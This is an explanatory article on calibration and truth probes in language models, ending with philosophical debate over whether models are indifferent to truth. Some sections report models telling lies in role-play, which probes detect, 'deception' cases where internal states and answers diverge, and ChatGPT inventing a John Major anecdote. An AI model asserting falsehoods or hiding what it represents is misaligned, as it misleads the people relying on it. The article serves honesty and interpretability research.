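# Whether language models can tell true, false and neither-true-nor-false statements apart, and what their calibration shows

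## Truth values, model confidence and how calibration is measured

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. When people ask a model whether something is true, its answer sometimes includes a degree of confidence. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers disagree about whether anything inside a model tracks truth, and whether a model can distinguish a false statement from one that is neither true nor false. Much of the evidence comes from calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

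Here are four statements that a model might have to judge:

- "The city of Mâcon is in France."
- "The city of Dharān is in Ecuador."
- "At noon on 1 January 2020, the number of coins in the Trevi Fountain was even."
- "Mary has stopped smoking", said of a woman who never smoked.

The statement about Mâcon is true. The statement about Dharān is false because the city is in Asia. The coin statement has a truth value, since the number of coins was either odd or even, but nobody counted them. The statement about Mary arguably has no truth value, because both it and its denial presuppose that she used to smoke. In *Many-Valued Logic*, Marcos, Přenosil and Egré credit that intuition to the philosophers Gottlob Frege and P. F. Strawson.

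Bivalence is the principle that every statement is either true or false, and a statement that is neither has a truth-value gap. A statement is *unknown* when it has a truth value but the speaker or model lacks the information to determine it. It is *indeterminate* when no fact settles whether it is true. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, gives an example of each. Anyone unsure whether Mary has 11 siblings can count them, but whether she has "many" siblings may stay unclear after the count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vagueness* explains the difference by saying that the question about 11 siblings is complete and the question about "many" is incomplete. Philosophers dispute whether every indeterminate statement also has a truth-value gap.

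Whether a statement is unknown depends on who is judging it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) point out in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that a model may never have seen the name Bissau in its training text. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is unknown to that model, but it is still false, as any atlas shows. Being unknown to a model is therefore different from lacking a truth value, since a false statement has one.

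### What a language model outputs

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. The network turns each token of the input into a list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of layers, and ends with one score for every token in its vocabulary. A last step converts the scores $z_1, \ldots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

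To write text, the software draws one token in a lottery weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the network again. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, use the question of who directed the film *Fight Club*. The draw may yield "David", and the next draw "Fincher". The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed after the tokens before it:

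$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If the model gives "David" a probability of 0.90 and then gives "Fincher" 0.98, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.88, the product of the two. Longer answers tend to get lower probabilities simply because they multiply more factors, so researchers often use the geometric mean $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$ instead, which is 0.94 here.

Those probabilities come from training, and what they mean depends on the kind of training. In pre-training, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to raise the probability of the token that comes next in a huge collection of web pages, books and code. A model with no further training is called a base model. Its probability of 0.90 for "David" is an estimate of how text with this beginning continues. Pre-training penalises probabilities that differ from the frequencies in the text, which is one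 reason to expect some calibration from a base model, but it does not separately reward truth. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, describe a textbook that prints a wrong answer to an exercise and then explains the mistake. A base model that continues an exercise in the same way predicts the text well but gives a wrong answer.

Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three methods. Instruction fine-tuning trains the model on requests paired with suitable responses. Preference fine-tuning, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains it towards responses that people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Lambert shows the effect of post-training with the unfinished sentence "The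 president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

Chan and colleagues argue that correctness is a fair standard for a model only after this sort of post-training, since a base model is not trained to be correct. After post-training, a high probability for "David" no longer just estimates how documents continue, because it also reflects which responses earned approval or reward. Results for base models therefore cannot be assumed to hold for assistants without a separate test.

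### What a probe reads

Between the input and the final probabilities, each layer of the network holds a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from these activations. For truth, they collect statements that people have labelled true or false, run each one through the model, and record the activations $h$ at a chosen layer, often at the last token. They fit the probe on some of the statements and test it on the others. The model itself does not change. A linear probe has the form

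$$\hat{y} = g(W h + b)$$

where $W$ and $b$ are the numbers that the probe learns and $g$ converts the result into a prediction. With only two labels, $W$ reduces to a single direction $w$ in the space of activations, and the verdict depends on which side of a flat boundary $h$ falls. If true and false statements separate along $w$, researchers call it a truth direction.

A probe's high accuracy on new statements shows that the labels can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model uses the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that the probe may have detected something that merely correlates with the property, or that later layers may not use what the probe found. A complex probe can also fit noise. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, says the problem arises because researchers train the probe after the model and for a different task, so the probe's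 success does not show whether the model uses the property in its own predictions.

Two checks help, within limits. One is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe. The difference, called selectivity, is small if the probe succeeds mainly by memorising. Belinkov warns that this control suits properties of single words and that its extension to whole sentences is less clear, which is awkward for truth, a property of whole statements. The other check removes the direction from the activations,

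$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^{\top} w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

and compares the model's outputs before and after. If they change, the deleted information probably contributed, though the deletion may have damaged something else too. If they stay the same, the model may still use the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

A probe's score is also not automatically a degree of confidence. Many probes return a distance from the boundary, and rescaling that distance to between 0 and 1 does not make it a probability. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad note that a score of 0.5 could mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe works poorly on that statement. A probe with only the labels "true" and "false" also has to assign one of them to the statement about Mary.

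### Three measures of confidence

In philosophy, a credence is a degree of belief in a statement, from 0 to 1. Whether language models have credences is in dispute, but researchers have practical ways to assign a number to a model's confidence. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts 27 methods into three families: those that use token probabilities, those that use the consistency of repeated answers, and those that ask the model how confident it is. Keeling and Street apply all three to an example about *Fight Club*.

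**Output probability.** The researcher gives the model the statement that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, asks whether it is true or false, and reads the probability of the token "True". If that is 0.75, the model's confidence by this measure is 0.75. Alternatively, the researcher can score the name itself with the product formula above. Either way, the result is the probability of a particular answer in a particular context. Kim and Kang (2026) stress in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that the same answer has a different token probability after a bare question than after a prompt that also requests a confidence rating.

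Researchers who want a two-way verdict may divide the probability of "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If "True" gets 0.60, "False" gets 0.20 and all other tokens share the remaining 0.20, the result for "True" is 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. This matters for statements without a truth value because the division discards any probability that the model gave to "Neither". The result therefore treats every statement as either true or false, even if the model would otherwise have answered "Neither".

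**Sampled agreement.** Here the researcher asks "Who directed Fight Club?" many times, in separate runs, and counts. If 95 of 100 answers name Fincher, confidence in Fincher is 0.95. If 40 name Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, it is 0.40. "Fincher" and "It was David Fincher" should count as one answer, so the researcher first groups the answers by meaning. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a common way to do this, in which a second model checks whether each of two answers implies the other. The spread over the groups then gives a single measure of uncertainty, semantic entropy:

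$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c) \ln p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$. For the 40–35–25 split this is 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three groups. With 95 answers for Fincher and 5 for one other director it is 0.20.

Sampled agreement and output probability are closely related. When the software draws tokens from the model's unaltered probabilities, the share of answers that name Fincher estimates the combined probability of every wording that names him. With five runs, the share can only change in steps of 0.2, which *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives as one reason not to read it as an exact probability.

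**Stated confidence.** The researcher asks how confident the model is that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and the model writes "75%". This works for almost any question and needs no access to the model's internals. It is also closest to what users see. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) observes, they get the generated text and not the probabilities behind it. Users also respond to hedges and refusals, which are harder to put on a scale. But the model produces "75%" by predicting and sampling tokens, just as it produces the director's name, so the next run may give "90%".

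One model could give "True" a probability of 0.75, name Fincher in 95 runs out of 100 and state a confidence of 90%. Researchers obtain these numbers in different ways, so they need not agree. A report that a model is "80% confident" is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

### Calibration and discrimination

Whichever measure researchers choose, they can compare it with the facts. For each of $N$ statements, let $c_i$ be the model's confidence that the statement is true, and let $y_i$ be 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The model is calibrated if, for every level of confidence $p$,

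$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$$

In other words, 80% of the statements that get a confidence of 0.8 are true. The same definition applies to answers, where $c_i$ is the confidence in an answer and $y_i$ indicates whether it is right. Calibration is a property of a set of judgements, so a single confidence of 0.8 in one statement is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates true statements from false ones, or right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect prediction are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

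Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. Researchers sort the judgements into groups, or bins, of similar confidence. In each bin $B_m$ they take the gap between the average confidence and the share that turned out true, and they average the gaps, weighted by the size of the bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

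The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both.

Two hypothetical models rate the same ten statements, seven true and three false. Model A gives all ten a confidence of 0.7. Model B gives each true statement 0.9 and each false one 0.1.

All of Model A's judgements fall into one bin, where the average confidence and the share of true statements are both 0.7, so the gap and the ECE are zero. The seven true statements each have a squared error of $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$, and the other three each have one of $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$. These errors total 2.1, so the Brier score is 0.21 per statement. Model B's judgements fall into two bins. It gives 0.9 to the statements in the upper bin, all of which are true, and 0.1 to those in the lower bin, none of which are true. The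 gap in each bin is 0.1, so the ECE is 0.1. Every squared error is 0.01, so the Brier score is 0.01.

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell true statements from false ones, while Model B is slightly underconfident but tells them apart every time. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that giving every response a confidence equal to overall accuracy brings the ECE to zero, even though right and wrong responses then have identical scores. A model can therefore be well calibrated using only the proportion of true statements in the test.

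Model B's fault is also easier to repair. Replacing 0.9 with 1 and 0.1 with 0 would make Model B perfect on these ten statements. Relabelling can't help Model A, because any rule that changes 0.7 to another number would still give all ten statements the same value.

The Brier score favours Model B because it responds to both properties. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) mentions that it splits into a calibration part and a "refinement" part. When all judgements in a bin share the same confidence, the split is exact:

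$$\text{BS} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)^2 + \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\text{acc}(B_m)\bigl(1 - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)$$

The refinement part is large when a bin mixes true and false statements. Model A has a calibration part of 0 and a refinement part of $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. Model B has a calibration part of 0.01 and a refinement part of 0.

Another advantage of the Brier score is that a model cannot improve its expected score by misreporting its confidence. If a statement has probability $q$ of being true and the model gives it $c$, the expected score is $(c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is lowest at $c = q$. ECE does not penalise misreporting in this way, as Model A shows, and it also depends on the choice of bins. If all ten of Model B's judgements are put into one bin, their average confidence is 0.66 and the share of true statements is 0.7, so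 the ECE falls from 0.1 to 0.04 although the model has not changed. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list this sensitivity among the main weaknesses of ECE and note that researchers rarely justify their choice of bins.

All of these formulas require $y_i$ to be 0 or 1. The statement about the coins in the Trevi Fountain has such a value, but nobody knows it, so calibration tests cover only statements that someone has checked. "Mary has stopped smoking" may have no such value. Experimenters can leave such statements out, or offer "neither" as a third answer and mark that answer right or wrong. But they cannot safely treat low confidence in a statement as high confidence that it is false. Model B's 0.1 for a false statement implies 0.9 for its denial only if one of the two must be true, and when neither is, both should get low confidence.

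Researchers who accept the same measurements still disagree about how to explain them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad support the view that models represent truth internally and that a suitable probe can read that representation. On a rival view, models only follow patterns in text and give true answers when true sentences are the likely ones. Keeling and Street are more sceptical, arguing that models may have credences but that nobody has yet shown that the available techniques measure them.

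## The view that models represent truth

Texts by different people mostly agree on the facts because they describe the same world. A travel guide, a railway timetable and a school essay may have no sentence in common, but all three will place Mâcon in France. A model trained to predict all of this text could learn each document's wording separately, but it would predict the text better if it learned where Mâcon is and used that fact wherever the city comes up. On this view, the model also represents whether a statement agrees with the facts it has learned.

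Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argue that predicting text requires a model to represent whether statements are true. A text is likely to follow "The sun orbits the Earth" by adding that people once believed this, but it is more likely to follow "The Earth orbits the sun" by moving on to the other planets. A model that cannot tell the two sentences apart will predict both continuations badly.

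Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, turn the argument into a calculation. They assume that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false near false. Each example in their artificial training text has two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "The capital city of France" and "Paris". With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts but does not check the first pair gives the correct second attribute the same probability every time:

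$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible attributes. A model that checks the first pair knows which kind of example it is reading. When there are very many attributes, the check lowers the average prediction loss by

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho \log_2 \rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits. That is a full bit if half the examples are true, but only about 0.08 bits if 99% are.

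Small transformers trained on such text first memorised the attributes. Then, more slowly, their activations for true and false examples moved to opposite sides of a flat boundary. In the simplest version, an attribute that matches the memorised one partly cancels the network's prediction, which leaves a shorter activation vector. A normalisation step then scales every vector to the same length, which makes the next prediction more confident after a true pair than after a false one.

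The same pressure exists in real text, but it is weaker. In a corpus of news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that annotators had marked 2.09% of event mentions as certainly false. Two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. These labels only roughly indicate false assertions, since an article can correctly report that something did not happen.

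### Probes with and without labels

The best-known attempts to find such a distinction date from 2022 to 2024 and used models far weaker than today's. Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained a probe (a small neural-network classifier) at each of five layers of OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B, each time training on five topics and testing on the sixth. At the best layer, accuracy averaged 71% for OPT and 83% for Llama 2, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama 2's results ranged from 92% on cities to 69% on elements.

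OPT averaged only 54% accuracy when asked directly, even with a few labelled examples in the prompt. The classifier also did better than the probability OPT assigned to the sentence, which depends heavily on the sentence's length and how common its words are. For example, OPT gave "Jennifer Aniston is a female person" a lower probability than "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress", but the classifier scored the first at 0.64 and the second at 0.08.

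The classifier was at most 64% accurate on 245 sentences that OPT had generated, or 71% after Azaria and Mitchell adjusted the threshold for "true". GPT-4 was 84% accurate on the same sentences when asked directly. Direct questions therefore failed partly because OPT was weak, and their failure is not evidence that models in general learn more than their answers show.

A classifier trained on labels may owe some of its success to the labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, removed them. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes–no question into two statements, one with the answer "Yes" and one with "No". It subtracts the average activation of each group, so that the probe cannot simply detect the word "Yes". The probe then gives the two statements probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, and training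 minimises the sum of two penalties:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \bigl[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\bigr]^2$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

The consistency penalty requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. On its own, it would allow the probe to output 0.5 for everything, so the confidence penalty pushes one of the two probabilities towards 0. The total penalty is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, compared with 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.5.

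Burns and colleagues interpret the confidence penalty as the law of excluded middle, by which they mean bivalence. If Mary never smoked, a sensible probe might give 0.1 to both "Mary has stopped smoking" and its denial. Its total loss would be 0.65, which is higher than if it gave 0.5 to both.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, covering tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews and choosing the ending of a story. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the datasets. For the other five, the probe trained without labels averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after an adjustment that balanced "yes" and "no". A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, so the probe without labels closed about a quarter of the gap between the models' own answers and the labelled probe.

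When UnifiedQA's prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of its answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy stayed above 82%. The model may have kept the right answer internally while imitating the errors in its prompt, or the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, since Burns and colleagues found that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect. Properties other than truth can also satisfy both penalties. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) repeats a 2023 objection that once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed, the most prominent remaining difference may not be knowledge.

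### Changing the model's verdict

The early studies left open whether probes detect truth or merely plausible text, and whether the models use what the probes find. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, took up both problems with three sizes of Llama 2. Their probe is very simple. It takes the average activation of the true statements, $\mu^+$, and subtracts the average for the false ones, $\mu^-$:

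$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

Logistic regression, the more common method, looks for the boundary that best separates the training examples. Other features can interfere, so the direction it finds may differ from the one along which the model encodes truth.

Negation helps to separate truth from plausibility. The most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. Across a set of negated sentences about cities, truth had a correlation of −0.63 with the log probability the 70B model assigned. A probe trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on such datasets. But in the two larger models, probes trained on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", scored over 95% on translations of Spanish words, a transfer that word frequency can't easily explain.

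To test whether the models use the direction, Marks and Tegmark gave them a statement about a Spanish word and had them label it TRUE or FALSE. During the computation they added $\theta$ to certain activations near the end of a false statement, or subtracted it for a true one. They measured the effect by the difference $PD$ between the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE":

$$\text{effect} = \frac{PD^-_{*} - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}$$

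Here $PD^-$ is the average for false statements, $PD^+$ the average for true ones, and $PD^-_{*}$ the average for false statements after the change. If false statements average −0.6, true ones average 0.6, and the change raises the average for false statements to 0.42, the effect is 0.85. An effect of 1 means that, after the change, the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. The formula for true statements swaps true and false.

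| Direction and its training data | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, cities and their negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Logistic regression, cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Difference of means, likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from sentences about cities can thus reverse a model's true-or-false answers about Spanish vocabulary, which is better evidence than accuracy alone that the model uses what the probe found. The last row weakens this conclusion, because a direction learned from text with no factual content also changed the answers a lot. Marks and Tegmark suspect this happened because truth and probability are closely correlated in the Spanish sentences, but they list the result as unexplained.

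### Negated sentences and the choice of layer

Azaria and Mitchell had trained their classifier on affirmative sentences, and Levinstein and Herrmann showed that it failed on sentences with "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions. They approximate the activation of a statement on topic $i$ as

$$a \approx \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

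where $\mu_i$ is the average for the topic, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones.

Among affirmative sentences, then, true and false differ along $t_G + t_P$, and a difference-of-means probe will pick out that direction. Among negated sentences they differ along $t_G - t_P$. How well the affirmative probe separates negated sentences depends on the product of the two:

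$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2$$

If the two directions are equally strong, the product is zero and the probe cannot separate true negated sentences from false ones. Training on both affirmative and negated sentences can isolate $t_G$.

At layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, $t_G$ separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with an AUROC of 0.98. A classifier built on $t_G$ was 94% accurate on topics it had not seen, compared with 85% for the method of Burns and colleagues. Logistic regression did just as well as the new classifier when its training data included negated sentences. But the new classifier did better when Bürger and colleagues had the model play roles, such as an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites. It sorted 104 clear lies and truthful replies with 94% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. Bürger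 and colleagues found the same two directions in Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2 models and called the pattern universal.

In April 2026, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi showed in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that how much of the variation related to truth $t_G$ and $t_P$ each account for depends on the layer. They trained probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, reporting most fully on Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7 of that model, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of this variation and $t_G$ for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had chosen, each accounted for about 33%. In later layers, $t_G$ accounted for more than $t_P$, whose share declined.

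These shares fit the product above, which is negative when $t_P$ is stronger, zero when the two are equal and positive when $t_G$ is stronger. From layer 4 to layer 10, a probe trained on affirmative sentences about cities ranked the negated ones almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0, but in the middle layers the same kind of probe handled negation well. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing. This partly supports the view that models represent truth, since the later layers contain a direction that works with or without "not".

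Other results from the study are less favourable. One task used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. A probe trained on the same task with two names scored an AUROC of only 0.57 on these statements, while one trained on the five-name version scored 0.82. The activations therefore carry information about whether the statements are correct, but along a different direction. Probes trained on sums with one operation also failed on sums with two or three. Putting "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements turned their truth directions almost at right angles to the original ones. Poulis and colleagues add that their harder statements are also longer, and that they looked only for linear directions at the final token.

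These failures do not rule out a general truth direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that truth directions of different generality coexist, some covering many domains and others only one. If so, a probe trained on a single task could pick up a narrow direction even when a broader one exists.

### When a probe and the model's answer disagree

If models represent truth, a model could give a false answer even when it represents the true one internally. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested this on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with yes–no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and short factual claims (CREAK). It compared the probabilities that the models gave to the possible answers with the outputs of linear probes. For GPT-J, the probe was more accurate than the model's answers on all three datasets,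 with 62.5% against 61.8% on BoolQ, 88.6% against 84.1% on SciQ and 71.0% against 50.4% on CREAK.

Much of this advantage came from better calibration. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 on little evidence, while the probe gives it 0.48. When these are converted to yes-or-no answers, the model's is "yes" and the probe's is "no", so if the correct answer is no, only the probe is scored as correct. But a probability of 0.48 hardly shows that the model knew the answer and failed to express it. Liu and colleagues call this pattern confabulation. They say that calibration "largely" explains the probes' success, but they don't give a percentage.

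Liu and colleagues reserve the word "deception", in quotation marks and with no claim about intentions, for cases where the probe is confidently right and the model's answer is confidently wrong. Such cases were rare on BoolQ and SciQ. CREAK had a significant number, but the probe also made many errors there, and they think a better prompt would have changed the results on that dataset.

Probes also have an unfair advantage, because they train on labelled examples of the task and the model does not. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its own answers scored 6.9 percentage points higher than the probe on SciQ and 4.0 higher on CREAK, but 1.7 lower on BoolQ. Averaging the probabilities from the probe and the model often worked better than using either alone. On SciQ, this raised GPT-J's score to 90.5%, so each must have contained information that the other lacked.

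Newer evidence for hidden knowledge is harder to put down to calibration. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact by ranking. For each question $q$ they pair every correct answer $a$ with every plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$, and they count how often a score $S$ puts the correct one first:

$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\bigl[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\bigr]$$

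where $\Omega$ is the set of pairs. With two correct answers and three wrong ones there are six pairs, and a score that orders five of them properly has $K = 0.83$. Rescaling a model's confidence leaves the order of the answers as it was, so it cannot change $K$.

Gekhman and colleagues compared scores based on output probabilities with a linear probe on about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a given book. The probe's $K$ was higher in all three models they tested, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but 14% for Llama 3 8B. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The probe had been trained on about 2,000 labelled questions of the same kinds, so some of its advantage may again come from training. Still, these models contained information about correct answers that their output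 probabilities did not fully reflect.

### What defenders concede

Supporters of the view are cautious about saying they have found "truth". Marks and Tegmark say that, because their statements are simple and uncontroversial, they cannot separate truth from related properties such as being commonly believed or being verifiable. In the artificial text used by Ravfogel and colleagues, the "true" attribute of a subject is the one that most often follows it. A model trained on documents that mostly gave the wrong capital for a country would learn to treat that capital as correct. Their result supports the view that models internally check whether a statement agrees with the training text, a check that is only as accurate as the text itself.

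Burns and colleagues add that their method works only if a model can evaluate a statement and does so while reading it, and they do not know when that happens. Azaria and Mitchell concede that knowing whether a model is sure or unsure may be more useful in practice than knowing whether a statement is true or false, but a two-way classifier does not distinguish sure from unsure.

These probes also do not allow for statements that are neither true nor false. Marks and Tegmark chose unambiguous statements for their main datasets, and Bürger and colleagues' formula gives $\tau$ only the values 1 and −1. Burns and colleagues leave questions that have no clear-cut answer to future work. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained probes with a third label to address this restriction.

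## The view that models follow text and are indifferent to truth

Pre-training compares a model's predictions with text, never with the things that the text describes. Suppose a training collection contains many passages about whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The claim is false, but 70% of the passages assert it, and nothing else in them indicates which are reliable. If a model gives "visible" a probability of $c$ and "invisible" the rest, its average prediction loss in bits is

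$$L(c) = -0.7\log_2 c - 0.3\log_2(1-c)$$

The loss is lowest, at 0.88 bits, when $c = 0.7$. A value of 0.1 would be closer to the truth but would raise the loss to 2.37 bits, so training pushes the model back towards the popular error.

Some critics conclude that a model's outputs depend on patterns in text and not on the facts. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reject this conclusion but quote two influential statements of it. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together linguistic forms without any model of the world. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model only models which words are likely to follow others, so its mechanisms cannot be sensitive to whether the words are true. He considers it a figure of speech to say that such a model "knows" something, just as it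 is to say that Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

High accuracy does not refute this view. Fisher (2024) observes in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* that "The capital of France is Paris" appears in text far more often than the same sentence with "Berlin", so a model of word patterns will usually get it right. The same process can produce detailed falsehoods. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. Fisher knew of no such incident, but the reply placed it in the summer of 1992 and described laughing onlookers and a soaked, smiling Major.

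Successful probes also leave open whether models are indifferent to truth. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Language Models Rational?* that tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, although the snow knows nothing about it. A model's activations might likewise let researchers tell which statements are true, although the model itself does not treat those statements as true or false. If so, a model that answers "neither" to the statement about Mary's smoking is only continuing the text as similar discussions usually continue.

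### Lying and bullshit

Several philosophers call this supposed indifference "bullshit", a term they take from Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*, first published in 1986. A liar has to pay attention to the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true, as long as it has the right effect.

Fisher gives the example of a politician who tells a crowd that the people make their town wonderful. He neither knows nor cares whether this is true, and he doesn't mind whether the crowd believes it, as long as he seems sincere. He is bullshitting even if it is true. Frankfurt, quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, says a bullshitter must hide "his enterprise". The politician wants to seem to be describing the town when he is trying to make a good impression.

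In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this idea to ChatGPT. They define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. They call it "hard" if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, and "soft" otherwise.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" confidently argues that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, whether or not it has intentions. If it has no intentions, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, they match its design, which is to produce convincing text. Such a program will be right more often than chance because true sentences are often likely ones, but this doesn't show that it aims at truth, since human bullshitters also say many true things.

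Hicks and colleagues make the charge of hard bullshit more tentatively. One version attributes the intention to the people who build or use the program. Another attributes it to ChatGPT itself, on the grounds that its development resembled artificial selection and gave it the function of imitating a human speaker. If that function counts as an intention, ChatGPT is trying to pass for someone with beliefs and aims. Hicks and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on controversial views about minds.

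*AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an article in Scientific American, objects to calling a chatbot's errors "hallucinations". When a man sees a dagger that is not there, his eyesight, which normally connects him to the world, has failed. The article argues that ChatGPT's false statements, by contrast, come from the same process as its true ones, and that this process is not meant to represent the world at all.

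The view of ChatGPT as a producer of likely, human-sounding text fits base models better than assistants. Post-training changes which answers are likely, and it can do so by rewarding correct ones.

### Why a text predictor's states may not be beliefs

Hofweber and colleagues discuss an argument that a model's internal states represent the world, but that none of these representations are beliefs. The argument does not depend on what the model intends.

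The argument starts from a common view in philosophy that a belief is defective if it is false. Someone who wrongly believes they are the head chef at a French restaurant is making a mistake, even if the belief makes them more confident in the kitchen. Merely imagining it would not be a mistake, because truth is the standard of correctness for belief but not for imagination.

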